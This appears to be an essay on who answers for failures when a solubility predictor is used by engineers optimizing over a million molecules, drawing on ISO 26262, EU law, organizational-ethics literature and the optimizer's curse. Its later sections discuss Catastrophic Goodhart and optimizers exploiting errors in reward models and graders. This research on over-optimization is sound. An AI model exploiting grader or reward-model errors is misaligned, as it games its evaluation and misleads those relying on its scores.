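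When a supplier builds a part to order, ISO 26262 requires a *development interface agreement* that sets out who does what. *Integration of Development Interface Agreement, Supplier Safety Assessment and Safety Management* (Frese, Hatebur and colleagues, 2018) describes how Ford and its partners approached this for driver assistance systems. The agreement specifies who is responsible for each document, when the other company can see it, and how closely that company will review it. Some documents never leave the supplier's premises, so the carmaker inspects them there. Each company has its own safety manager, but the carmaker is responsible for the overall system.

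Frese and colleagues also want the carmaker's reviewers to concentrate on engineering documents instead of descriptions of the supplier's process. For each technical safety requirement, a reviewer can find the supplier's version and check that the supplier understood it correctly. That would be a good way to catch the kind of misunderstanding that Mao and colleagues found between biomedical and data scientists. Frese and colleagues say that pilot projects applied their method successfully, but they don't report how many faults it caught, and the lead author works for Ford.

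ISO notes that a company can manage its internal suppliers the same way as outside ones, so the drug company's two teams could sign such an agreement. The analogy with cars is weaker in another respect, because a car doesn't search for the conditions under which its brake controller misbehaves, while an optimizer does something close to that. An assumption that held last month may fail after the engineers double the number of attempts, so somebody has to check it again whenever the optimizer changes.

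### Separate companies under European law

When the two teams belong to different companies, the law may already assign an owner. The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives most of the duties for a high-risk AI system to its provider, broadly the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and judging whether people are creditworthy. Under Article 25, the provider and any company that supplies "tools, services, components, or processes" for the system must have a written agreement that specifies the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to meet its obligations. The supplier therefore has to help the provider but does not become the owner. Under the same article, a company that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider.

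A training environment or grader plausibly falls under Article 25. The Act's explanatory recitals mention components and services that a provider uses for training, testing and evaluating models, which closely matches what sellers of environments and graders supply. But recitals don't bind a court, and the article itself covers things "used or integrated in" a high-risk system. A seller could argue that its grader shaped the system but was never used in it. Suppliers that publish their tools under a free and open-source license are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model.

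The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the date when most of the high-risk duties would take effect. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so the original date may no longer hold. The duties would almost certainly not apply to the solubility project anyway, because predicting solubility isn't on the list of high-risk uses and the Act exempts systems that exist only for scientific research.

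The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which covers compensation after harm, is due to apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, and an injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the damage, not that the manufacturer was careless. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer if the component made the whole product defective. The component maker has a defense if the defect came from the product's design or the manufacturer's instructions, which would help a seller who built a bad grader exactly to order.

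The case for calling a grader a component is weaker here. The directive defines a component as something integrated into a product or interconnected with it. A simulator that trains a controller but doesn't ship with it seems more like a wind tunnel than a part of the airplane. A claimant could reply that the simulator's errors persist in the controller, but that stretches the definition. If a grader does ship with the product, as when a medical program uses one to screen its answers before a patient sees them, it is very probably a component.

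The drug company could not use the directive to recover the cost of its 100 compounds. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for harm such as injury, damage to their property or loss of their personal data. Two companies have to rely on their contract to settle a claim for wasted money.

### An agreement for the solubility project

At the drug company, half a page would have been enough. The thresholds below are invented, like the rest of the example.

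> **Agreement on the use of the solubility predictor**
>
> 1. The project needs 100 compounds that dissolve well in water. High scores are only a way to find them.
> 2. The head of compound selection owns the predictor and the search as a combination, and can stop the search, reject a list or hold the laboratory order.
> 3. The chemists guarantee a typical error of 0.7 log units for molecules that nobody chose by their predicted solubility. They guarantee nothing about the top of a ranked list.
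> 4. The chemists assume that every molecule weighs less than 500 daltons and passes the agreed test of similarity to the training compounds. The predictor must return an error, never a number, for a structure it can't read.
> 5. The engineers will rank one million molecules and keep the top 100. They will tell the chemists before they enlarge the library, change the score or let a program invent new molecules.
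> 6. The engineers will label each molecule that breaks an assumption in clause 4, stating which one and by how much. The owner will decide in writing whether to keep it.
> 7. The chemists will review the list within five working days. The laboratory will then make 10 compounds, drawn at random from the list, and the owner will see the measurements before ordering the rest.
> 8. The chemists will repair the predictor and the engineers will repeat the search. The owner's budget will pay for failed compounds.
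> 9. This agreement lapses when either team changes its program. Any signatory may attach a dissent.
>
> *Signed by the owner, the lead chemist and the lead engineer*

Clause 5 matters most. Once the chemists read "one million" and "top 100", they can object that their accuracy figure doesn't apply, and clause 3 records the objection. Clause 7 is a safeguard in case nobody raises it. If the errors on the 10 compounds vary by about 0.7 log units, their average is uncertain by about 0.7/√10, or 0.22. A typical shortfall of one log unit, meaning compounds ten times less soluble than predicted, would therefore be obvious before the company paid for the other 90.

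Clause 8 will probably cause the most argument. It charges the owner for failures the owner didn't technically cause, which gives the owner a reason to read the list. It also keeps the chemists from being charged whenever someone tells them "your model caused it." A larger project might also want a separate validator, since an owner with a delivery date has some of the same incentives as the engineers.

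### An owner who understands neither half

One objection is that few people know both solubility chemistry and large-scale search. If the company appoints a manager who knows neither, that person will approve work without understanding it. The appointment could even make things worse, because each team may be less careful once somebody else is officially responsible.

Older fields already partly address this. Part 2 of ISO 26262 aims to ensure that people's competence matches their responsibilities, and ISO expects organizations to have a system for managing competence. Under the 2011 guidance published by the FDIC, a bank that hires outside validators should have someone inside the bank who can understand and evaluate their work, which is a lower standard than being able to do it. The head of compound selection doesn't have to be able to retrain the predictor, but needs to follow a chemist's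 explanation of where it fails and notice when the engineers are about to use it there.

This answer works well for known limits and less well for faults that appear only when the two halves are combined. No chemist could have given the owner a complete list of the strange substructures that a language model might write. Most projects can probably do no better than an owner who knows one half well and has a specialist in the other half on call. The tokamak project was luckier, because the person who wrote the thesis on its simulator also worked on the controller. A company that can't find or train such a person may not be ready to run the search at full strength.

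A related worry is that a group of six researchers can't meet all 43 of NASA's requirements for every script. But NASA's standard automatically covers only models that support critical decisions, meaning decisions that could significantly affect human safety or the success of a mission. Managers choose whether to include other models. A search that takes an afternoon of computing time could reasonably go ahead under clauses 2, 3 and 5 alone.

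### The owner as scapegoat

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish raises a more troubling objection in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argues that people often blame an automated system's failure on a human who had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's analogy, the human absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

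One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open. The light in the control room depended on the signal sent to the valve, not on the valve's position, so the operators thought the valve had closed. They made decisions that worsened the accident, and much of the early blame fell on them. The designers of the light had in effect given the operators a bad proxy for the valve's position.

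A named owner could easily end up in the same position. Suppose the company appoints a project manager, but the search runs overnight on a schedule the manager didn't set, and the list of compounds arrives the morning the laboratory order is due. The manager signs the form and is blamed when the compounds fail.

The usual reply is to give the owner real power, which is why clause 2 includes the right to stop the search. But a written right doesn't show that the owner has influence in practice. The 2011 bank guidance suggests that validators' influence may show in "a pattern of actual instances" in which their findings changed a model or its use. The same test would suit an owner. If a company can't name one occasion when an owner delayed a search or sent back a list, either its projects have gone unusually well or the owner has no real power.

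Porter and colleagues' conditions for blame also offer some protection, since an owner who had no real choice doesn't meet them. If the research director overrules an owner who wanted to wait for the 10 test compounds, the director has made the decision and should sign for it.

Elish's argument is therefore a good reason to reject owners without authority, time or access to both teams, but a weaker reason to have no owner at all. Three Mile Island's operators took much of the blame even though they had too little information. Leaving the drug company's handover without an owner would not have given anyone better information, and the blame would probably have fallen on the less popular team.

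## The case that the organization is responsible

Suppose the drug company replaced its chemists and engineers with equally good ones but kept the same plan. The new chemists would hand over a program and an accuracy figure, the new engineers would sort a million molecules, and the company would probably buy another 100 useless compounds.

A fourth view is that the organization is at fault, because someone in it divided the work so that neither team learned what the other knew. Blaming either team would leave that division in place, and so would appointing an owner without the power to change it.

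### The problem of many hands

The argument began as one about governments. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. Thompson, a political theorist, disliked both usual solutions, which are to blame whoever is at the top or to blame the whole group.

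Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, describes four levels at which the problem arises. No single person in a company makes all the decisions about a program. Separate groups write its parts, and some parts come from outside the company. The finished program depends on other programs, and it runs on hardware that can also be at fault.

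Machine learning divides the work among more people. One group chooses the data, another turns the problem into a task, and a third trains many versions of the model and keeps the one with the best score. A bias in the data can grow when someone selects among the versions. Cooper and colleagues also find it hard to separate a component maker's duty to state the limits of its use from the user's duty to check that it suits the job. At the drug company, nobody stated the limits or made the check.

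Nissenbaum also complained that programmers excuse their errors as inevitable "bugs". Statistical models make this excuse more plausible. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. Its developers can fairly call some mistakes expected, but they may also call a large drop in accuracy a "bug" when their own negligence caused it. The chemists' 0.7 can be misused in the same way. One disappointing compound is within the normal error, but that error doesn't explain why 100 compounds would nearly all miss in the same direction.

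### "Someone else would have done it"

Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that if we hold only the organization responsible, either all of its members are equally to blame or all of them escape blame, whatever each one did. Blaming individuals can also go wrong, because some could not have prevented the outcome and others publicly "take responsibility" without suffering any consequences. Both mistakes weaken people's incentives to act responsibly.

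Even so, Thompson thinks we can hold individuals responsible more often than people suppose. For a person to be responsible, their acts or omissions must have helped cause the outcome, and they must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion. These conditions are close to Porter and colleagues' account of blame, but Thompson pays more attention to the excuses people in organizations use.

One of those excuses is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", and the story about replacing both teams is a version of it. If it clears the first chemist, it also clears every replacement, so nobody is responsible. The story doesn't excuse the people who were there, but it is still useful for prevention because it suggests that hiring new people won't help.

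Ignorance is also often a weak excuse. Thompson argues that an executive can be responsible for a mistake without having foreseen it, if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. The drug company's research director may never have thought about the top of a ranked list, but any research director should expect two teams that never talk to misunderstand each other.

Thompson also recommends describing the outcome narrowly. It may be impossible to say who caused "the environmental harm" from the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, but easier to say who failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. Likewise, many people contributed to the purchase of 100 useless compounds, but only a few could have arranged for the chemists to see the list first.

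None of this determines who should pay. Thompson (2004), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, notes that we can call one official more responsible than another without implying that the two owe compensation in the same proportion. This distinction should make it easier for the drug company to discuss what happened without arguing about budgets.

The organizational view is strongest in large disasters. Thompson concedes that the damage in these cases can exceed what we could reasonably blame on the individuals, even after adding up all their faults.

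### How engineers describe their duties

Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents. They asked about harms the interviewees' work might cause. The interviewees generally acknowledged the harms but considered addressing them somebody else's job, almost always someone outside their own team.

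Widder and Nafus trace this partly to modularity, the practice of splitting software into parts so that a programmer can work on one without knowing the details of the others. The practice is sensible, but they argue that it also teaches programmers to disregard whatever lies outside their own part, including the people their work affects.

One academic developed a general procedure for optimizing machine-learning models. Asked whether any use of it would worry him, he mentioned only "general ways in which you can abuse machine learning". An engineer who built translation demos said people cared more about "the performance numbers" than about the meaning of the translation, and that final responsibility lay with the client. A student building cancer detection software couldn't judge the limits of his images and said, "I don't know what the X-ray machine looks like".

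Another engineer's superiors had not told him to worry about such questions, and he gave a simpler reason for not thinking about them: "I don't have time allocated during my normal week".

A client asked one team for software to track the movements of garment workers. An engineer on the team looked beyond her assigned part and watched the client's videos. She saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realized that the software would report anyone who took a break. Her team kept putting the project off until the client withdrew. Widder and Nafus think she may have been the only one who inspected the data. As with trajectories, the division of labor gave most people no reason to look at the material that would have shown them the problem.

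The study supports the claim that divided work narrows people's sense of duty, but these interviews were about ethics, so applying the claim to exploits is an inference. An engineer who thinks military uses are none of his business might still be embarrassed to learn that his search had returned useless results.

Nahar, Zhou and colleagues study a problem closer to the drug company's in *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (2021). They interviewed 45 practitioners from 28 organizations about how data scientists and software engineers build products together. They then sent the interviewees a draft of their findings, and the ten who replied broadly agreed with it.

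Many teams that trained models started with only a vague goal. One interviewee said "there isn't always an actual spec" of what data the customer has or what the model should do with it. Another team couldn't decide which data mattered because nobody had made clear what the model was supposed to cover. Such a team can't state a range of validity because it doesn't know what range anyone needs. The requirements that model teams did receive rarely went beyond accuracy and data security.

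Responsibility for testing was also unclear. Model teams often told Nahar and colleagues that their job ended once they had evaluated a model for accuracy and delivered it. In several organizations, the product team had no plans to test the model with the rest of the product either, or tested them together only ad hoc.

Together, these findings describe a gap just like the one at the drug company. However, the interviewees cited for the first finding come from different organizations than those cited for the second, so the study doesn't show that any one organization had both halves of the gap. Some may well have had both, since Nahar and colleagues could interview only one person at several of the organizations and heard only one side.

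### Meetings and shared bosses

Making the teams talk to each other may not bring out the facts that matter. Stasser and Titus, cited by Mao and colleagues, found that groups tend to discuss what their members already know in common and neglect what only one member knows. The chemists and engineers could discuss solubility for an hour without anyone mentioning the million molecules.

Mao and colleagues conclude from their interviews that more shared understanding of the subject doesn't always help collaborators. Breakdowns in that understanding helped scientific discovery, provided that the two sides were building a stronger shared understanding of how to work together. This is a reason to schedule a point at which the chemists must challenge the engineers' list. If a company only tries to get both teams to see the problem the same way, it could lose the disagreement it needs.

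Good relations and a shared boss may not be enough either. *On the Interaction between Software Engineers and Data Scientists* (Busquim, Villamizar and colleagues, 2024) examines a project in Rio de Janeiro to build a system that proposes settlements in legal disputes. The project's two data scientists and six software engineers were in separate squads with their own planning and daily meetings. The squads shared a product owner, the person who sets a software team's priorities.

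The researchers interviewed two people from each squad. All four viewed the relationship positively, but neither squad always knew what the other was doing, which led to errors when they connected the model to the rest of the system. The interviewees thought the squads could have found errors earlier if they had collaborated better. This is only one project, and a product owner has a narrower job than the owner of a combined system. Still, it's a useful warning to any company that expects to solve the problem just by naming an owner.

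### Work that crosses company lines

If the chemists and engineers work for different firms, there is no single organization to blame. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) argues that most work on accountability wrongly concentrates on one organization at a time. Even a home thermostat may use data from a national weather service, which gets readings from thermometers that other people own.

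Companies in such a chain depend on one another without having decided to work together, and may know little about companies one or two steps away. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the "accountability horizon". Their paper is a conceptual argument, but *Position is Power* (2025) gives a concrete example. Several companies can each add standing instructions to the same language model before a customer uses it, and each sees only its own. The model responds to the combined instructions, which possibly no company has read in full.

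*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that a risk can come from how several companies' technologies interact. It proposes dividing responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm. These criteria are reasonable, but they can assign responsibility to different companies. In the solubility example, the chemists know most about the predictor's errors, while the engineers control the search.

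*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) rejects a conclusion that may tempt some companies, that nobody can answer for an AI supply chain because nobody designed it. The paper accepts that these chains seem to have grown without a plan, but people made the arrangements and can change them. It says the lack of planning has encouraged an assumption of minimal responsibility, which benefits the more powerful companies.

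Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to harm. Recourse stops the harm, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention reduces it before it happens. Recourse is a useful addition to the duties at the drug company, because the person who can cancel the laboratory order may be neither the one who can fix the predictor nor the one who pays. A director can quickly assign all four jobs within one company, but two firms have to negotiate them, and the firm with less bargaining power may end up with duties it can't fulfill.

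Hopkins and colleagues reason about simplified markets and don't measure how well real companies perform these jobs. Better evidence may take a while because *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that researchers have documented relatively little about how the companies in these chains are connected.

### Structures and exploits

The interview studies are good evidence about how people understand their jobs. Similar complaints came from start-ups, large technology companies and a court project in Rio, so one badly run firm can't explain them. But none of the studies counted exploits, and none shows which company structure would produce fewer of them.

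Nahar and colleagues found no clear overall link between organizational structure and problems. They report fewer problems where the product and model teams started work in parallel, but only two of the 28 organizations did this. They also found that model teams were noticeably happier when they could hire their own data suppliers, though a happy team may still have a bad grader.

Recommendations from practitioners have a similar weakness. In *Towards Effective Collaboration between Software Engineers and Data Scientists* (Busquim, Araújo and colleagues, 2024), seven practitioners discussed common advice for such teams, including defining clear responsibilities, and gave concrete examples of how it could help. Their examples make the advice plausible, but nobody measured whether teams that followed it made fewer errors.

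These interview studies also predate today's much stronger optimizers. The study by Mao and colleagues came out in 2019, and the newest came out in 2024. A better test would give several groups the same flawed simulator and the same optimizer, divide the work differently in each group, and count the exploits each group caught before ordering anything from a laboratory.

### If everyone is responsible

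Blaming the organization can be a comfortable way to avoid changing anything. "If everyone is responsible, no one is likely to do anything about it", Thompson writes. One of his examples is the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks. It deliberately avoided blaming individuals and named a "failure of imagination" as one of the main causes. When it discussed management, it wrote sentences such as "Information was not shared", without identifying who should have shared it. Thompson objects that nobody could tell from this which jobs to redesign.

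Engineers interviewed by Widder and Nafus also often used the passive voice for decisions they could have made differently. The drug company could easily write a postmortem, an account of what went wrong and what will change, which concludes that "limitations were not communicated", and then send everyone to a workshop on communication.

The best reply is that people make an organization's decisions, and managers make many of the important ones, such as setting deadlines. Some of the teams that Nahar and colleagues studied released models they considered subpar because they had run out of time. Similarly, CMLKevin and Sun report that project leads at Chinese developers won't accept delays for checking environments.

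Managers also decide whom to hire. One data scientist told Nahar and colleagues that they had struggled to convince a team lead to hire an engineer. *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2023) describes an organization with one software engineer for every four machine-learning scientists, which left the engineers little time to help. Someone in the organization chose that ratio or at least approved the budget that produced it.

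Incentives can corrupt a grader even when the people who build it know its grades are wrong. Thompson discusses the agencies that rated the risk of mortgage securities before the financial crisis that began in 2007. Investment banks pressed relentlessly for high ratings, and rating these securities brought in nearly half of Moody's revenue in the year before the collapse. Some of the agencies' analysts knew they were giving high ratings to nearly worthless securities. A company would create a small version of this problem if it paid its chemists a bonus whenever the engineers' search met its target.

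Most of the evidence about managers in AI projects comes from the people who work for them. Only five of the 45 people that Nahar and colleagues interviewed were managers, and managers might reasonably complain about deadlines that somebody else set. Thompson admits that the search for whoever designed the organization can then run into the problem of many hands again. Some of the designers will have left, and others will have known about a defect without having the power to fix it.

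He proposes that an organization appoint particular people to watch how it divides its work and to change the division, or recommend changes, when it causes trouble. If they neglect this, it will be clear who is to blame for the next failure. These overseers would answer for how the company sets up all its searches, whereas the owner of a combined system answers for only one. In a small company, the owner and the overseer might be the same person.

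Thompson wants the overseers to be both independent and knowledgeable. He concedes that these qualities conflict, since people often learn how an organization really works from friends inside it. He also warns against giving overseers a second job that conflicts with oversight. Before the Gulf oil spill, one American agency was responsible for both promoting offshore drilling and keeping it safe, and the government later split it up. A drug company could follow the same principle by not letting whoever has promised 100 compounds by June review the handovers.

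Under this approach, it also matters whether a failure is the first of its kind. After the first 100 compounds fail in the laboratory, the research director might fairly say that the danger in the handover wasn't obvious. But the director now knows about the defect and has the power to correct it. If the next project again begins with a program and an accuracy figure but no conversation between the teams, the director is largely responsible for what follows, however many other people take part.

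## Whether the loss can be divided between the model and the optimizer

A research director who accepts responsibility for the 100 compounds will still hear two explanations of the failure. The engineers say the predictor was wrong about those molecules before anyone searched for them. The chemists say their predictor was as accurate as they had promised and the problem began with the search. A result from decision analysis shows that both explanations can be true, though much of the disagreement over who should answer for the failure is about which one is right.

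### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed. This holds even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero, because an option is more likely to come first if its estimate is too high.

Their simplest example has three options, each with a true value of zero. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the average disappointment is also 0.85. It rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

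The errors don't have to be normal. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that compares the option that looks best with the one that really is best. The first has the higher estimate and the second has the higher true value, so the first must be overestimated by at least as much as the second. The second option's error averages zero because nobody chose it for its estimate, so the average disappointment with the first can't be negative.

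Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, since a clearly better option tends to win on merit. They help less than Smith and Winkler originally thought. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a *Correction to* their own paper, reported that with true values of −1, 0 and 1 the average disappointment is 0.54 and not 0.22. (Their simulation had a bug, and a reader at a consulting firm noticed.)

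### A million molecules

For the solubility project, let V be the amount by which a molecule's true solubility exceeds the library's average, and let E be the predictor's error. The molecule's score, also measured from the average, is S = V + E. Assume V and E are independent and normal, with mean zero and standard deviations σV and σE. The scores have a standard deviation of √(σV² + σE²).

Write m(n) for the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is the same quantity as the 0.85 for three options. The best of n molecules has an expected score of

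m(n) × √(σV² + σE²)

Part of that score is real solubility and the rest is error. For independent normal variables, the error's expected share of any score equals its share of the variance, σE² / (σV² + σE²). Multiplying the two expressions gives the winner's expected error, which is the amount by which it will fall short of its score:

expected shortfall = m(n) × σE² / √(σV² + σE²)

If one unit equals the chemists' 0.7 log units, then σE = 1. If true solubilities in the library vary by the same amount, then σV = 1 too, and on average half of every score is error.

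| Molecules searched | Winner's expected score | Its expected true value | Typical overstatement of its solubility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 6 times |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 40 times |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 250 times |

The company ordered the top 100, not just the winner. Their average score is 5.6 and their average true value is 2.8, so a typical one is about 90 times less soluble than predicted. Each has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of matching or beating its prediction. Ordinary error plus selection is therefore enough to make all 100 fall short of their predictions.

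The validation report was accurate throughout. If the chemists measured every molecule in the library, they would still find a typical error of 0.7 log units.

Equal variation is a pessimistic assumption. If the true solubilities varied three times as much as the errors, the top 100 would typically be seven or eight times less soluble than predicted. That is still bad, but many drug projects could tolerate it.

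### An optimistic forecast or a bad purchase

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post that shares its title with Smith and Winkler's paper, points out that the curse is an overly optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. The table supports this, since the winner from a million molecules is truly 3.4 units better than average, while the winner from ten is only 1.1 units better. The engineers found the company better molecules by searching harder, although this also made the forecast less accurate.

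Whether the company lost anything depends on what it needed. Most of the 100 compounds will do if the project needs one that is two units above average, but almost none will if it needs five, and in that case the company shouldn't have placed the order.

Smith and Winkler recommend treating estimates with "disciplined skepticism" and using Bayesian methods to pull them toward what one would have expected beforehand. In this example, that means halving every score. The ranking stays the same, so the engineers would send the laboratory the same list, but with a predicted average of 2.8 units instead of 5.6. The company could then decide whether 2.8 was worth paying for.

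The two teams could have calculated the right adjustment together in about five minutes, but neither could have done it alone, because it takes one number from each. The chemists know that the typical error is 0.7 log units. The engineers can see from their million scores that the standard deviation is about 0.99. The error therefore accounts for 0.7² / 0.99², or about half, of the variance in the scores.

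They would also have to discuss how the chemists trained the predictor. Training that minimizes squared error discourages extreme guesses, so many machine-learning predictors already pull their scores toward the average. A predictor that did this perfectly would remove the curse for molecules like those in its training data. If the engineers then halved its scores, they would be too pessimistic.

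### Rare errors that fill the list

With normally distributed errors, a harder search still finds better molecules. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential function.

An optimizer could accept only options that score above some threshold, and then raise the threshold. If the errors are independent of the true values and have light enough tails, the average true value of the accepted options keeps rising for as long as better options exist. But if the errors have much heavier tails than the true values, nearly every extreme score comes from an extreme error, and the average true value of the accepted options falls back to the average for all options.

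A small change to the solubility example has much the same effect. Suppose the predictor overrates one molecule in 10,000 by eight units, perhaps because it misreads an unusual ring. Its typical error rises only from 1 to 1.003. If the chemists test it on 800 compounds, they have a 92% chance of missing the problem. But the library of a million contains about 100 such molecules, and they will take roughly nine in ten of the places on the engineers' list, even though their true solubility is close to the library's average.

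Here the engineers can fairly say that the fault existed before they ran anything. The chemists can reply that any reasonable test of 800 compounds would probably have missed it, and that almost nobody would have come across one of these molecules without a search for high scores.

Kwa and colleagues checked two reward models, programs that score a language model's answers, and found scores consistent with light tails. This is only mildly reassuring, because the errors may depend on the true values. In one of their examples, the predictor is perfect for very good and very bad options but noisy for middling ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality and have light tails, yet the highest scores all go to middling options. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a dependence of this kind explains why earlier researchers saw quality fall when they optimized hard against reward models.

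Leaving the range of validity is worse still, because the chemists' 0.7 doesn't describe the errors there. The formula for the shortfall therefore no longer applies, and neither team has another estimate.

### Half each

Where the formula is valid, it confirms that both teams caused the shortfall. The shortfall would be zero if σE were zero, however many molecules the engineers searched. It would also be zero if they took one molecule at random, however bad the predictor was, because m(1) = 0.

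*A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) splits the winner's curse another way, into a part due to real differences between the competitors and a "selection premium". In the normal case, the premium is proportional to the size of the random variation multiplied by the expected maximum of K draws. At the drug company, one team would supply the first factor and the other team the second. There is no natural way to divide a product between its factors, so this split does not show how to divide the blame.

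Game theory offers a rule for dividing the loss, the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. It assigns each contributor the average of what it adds to the total over every order in which the contributors could be added. The loss occurs only when the prediction error and the selection are both present, so whichever is added second adds all of it. Each is second in one of the two possible orders, so each is assigned half the loss.

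The equal split follows entirely from symmetry. It would be the same if only the chemists or only the engineers had been careless, and it doesn't account for who could have prevented the loss. It also depends on who is counted as a cause. If the manager who ordered all 100 compounds without a trial batch was a third necessary cause, each share drops to a third, so both teams have a reason to blame more people.

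If the predictor overrates every molecule by one unit, even a molecule chosen at random will fall short of its prediction, and that part of the loss belongs to the model alone. The laboratory could measure it by making a few random molecules from the library along with the winners. The teams share any additional shortfall among the winners.

### Parts that have no specification

People who build software often assign blame by looking for the part that broke its specification. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) explains why this works for a tax program. One component calculates income and another calculates deductions, and each answer is either right or wrong given its inputs. If the deductions are wrong only because the income was wrong, the fault is in the income component.

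Machine-learned components have no such specification. Kästner and colleagues cite an example from earlier research on a program that captions pictures. It labeled one picture "A blender sitting on top of a cake", though there was no blender. A detector had reported a blender with low confidence. A language model had turned the detected words into 500 candidate sentences, with this one ranked 108th. A third component had then picked it. All three components did something questionable, but nothing their developers had ruled out.

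Replacing one part with a perfect version doesn't show how to divide the loss either. The program captioned another picture "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", when the "computer" was only a keyboard. The researchers corrected the detector's output by hand, and the caption got worse, because it now included a person who wasn't there. The later components had apparently learned to work with an imperfect detector. Similarly, a drug company's results could get worse after its chemists improved the predictor, if its engineers had tuned their search around the old one's errors.

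Kästner and colleagues think ordinary software is less tidy than the tax program suggests. Two blog plugins can each do exactly what their developers intended and yet garble a post when both edit the same characters. Still, a developer can usually write a better specification afterward. The chemists' 0.7 describes an average, so no single prediction can violate it.

### Who could have avoided the loss cheaply

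Lawyers and economists can assign losses more practically by asking what each assignment would make people do next time. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could have prevented it at the lowest cost.

The formula lets us compare the drug company's three options. If the chemists halved their typical error, the shortfall of the best molecule in a million would drop from 3.4 units to 1.1, and its true value would rise from 3.4 to about 4.35. That would be the best outcome, but it might take years of measurements. If the engineers searched only 1,000 molecules, the shortfall would drop to 2.3, but the true value would also drop to 2.3. Adjusting the scores would eliminate the expected shortfall and require only a conversation.

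So whoever could most easily have started that conversation was best placed to avoid the loss. Here that was probably the engineers, since they knew they were about to sort a million molecules and the chemists didn't. Who is best placed depends on the fault. If the program returns 99 for structures it can't read, the chemists can fix it in a minute. If a misread ring fills the list, a chemist might recognize the pattern at a glance, but only after an engineer has shown them the list.

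Calabresi's test is much more useful than an equal split because it identifies an action someone should take. Its weakness here is that the cost of avoiding a loss depends on what each team knows, which the company largely decided when it divided the work.

In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the economist Bengt Holmström proved that when people jointly produce one result and nobody can observe each person's effort, no rule for dividing the entire result among them will generally lead everyone to make the efficient effort. Suppose a failed order costs $100,000, and the chemists could prevent it with $60,000 of extra measurements. The company would gain $40,000 if they did. But if each team pays half of any loss, the measurements save the chemists only $50,000, so they won't make them.

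One of Holmström's solutions is to bring in an outsider who can make every member face the full consequences. Here the outsider would collect $100,000 from each of the two teams for a single $100,000 failure. That would be hard to explain to either team, and the outsider would profit from the failure.

His result relies on effort being hidden, but the most important actions at the drug company are easy to observe. Anyone can check whether the engineers told the chemists how many molecules they would search, and whether the chemists replied. The company can hold each team responsible for those actions without deciding what share of the 100 compounds it ruined.

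### A dispute about molecule generators

Chemists have argued a version of this in print. In *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, Renz and colleagues (2019) warned that programs that invent molecules can fail in ways the usual performance measures don't detect. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) re-examined one of those experiments and disputed its interpretation in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*.

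Renz and colleagues used public data on which molecules are active against each of three proteins. They split each dataset in half and trained three predictors of the same type. The first two learned from the same half but started from different random numbers, and the third learned from the other half. Three molecule generators then searched for molecules that the first predictor scored highly. The first predictor's scores climbed, but the other two predictors' scores lagged well behind and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting quirks of the predictor and data they had optimized against.

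Langevin and colleagues suspected the predictors. They set aside a tenth of each dataset, added close chemical relatives of those molecules, and compared the predictors on this sample, which no generator had influenced. The predictors already disagreed. For one protein, the first predictor gave its top-rated molecules scores of 0.5 to 0.6, while the third gave them less than 0.2. The datasets were small and noisy, with 667 to 842 molecules each and as few as 40 active ones. The gap that Renz and colleagues had seen was no larger than expected from this initial disagreement.

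They then set up two cases in which the predictors agreed from the start, one with a more uniform dataset and one with more conservative predictor settings. When they ran the same three generators again, the gap largely disappeared.

Langevin and colleagues blame the predictors and their data, but their evidence fits the optimizer's curse at least as well. They too selected molecules by the first predictor's score before looking at the third's, and the two scores disagreed more as the first rose. Sorting by the first score was enough to produce this gap, so their result doesn't show that selection is harmless.

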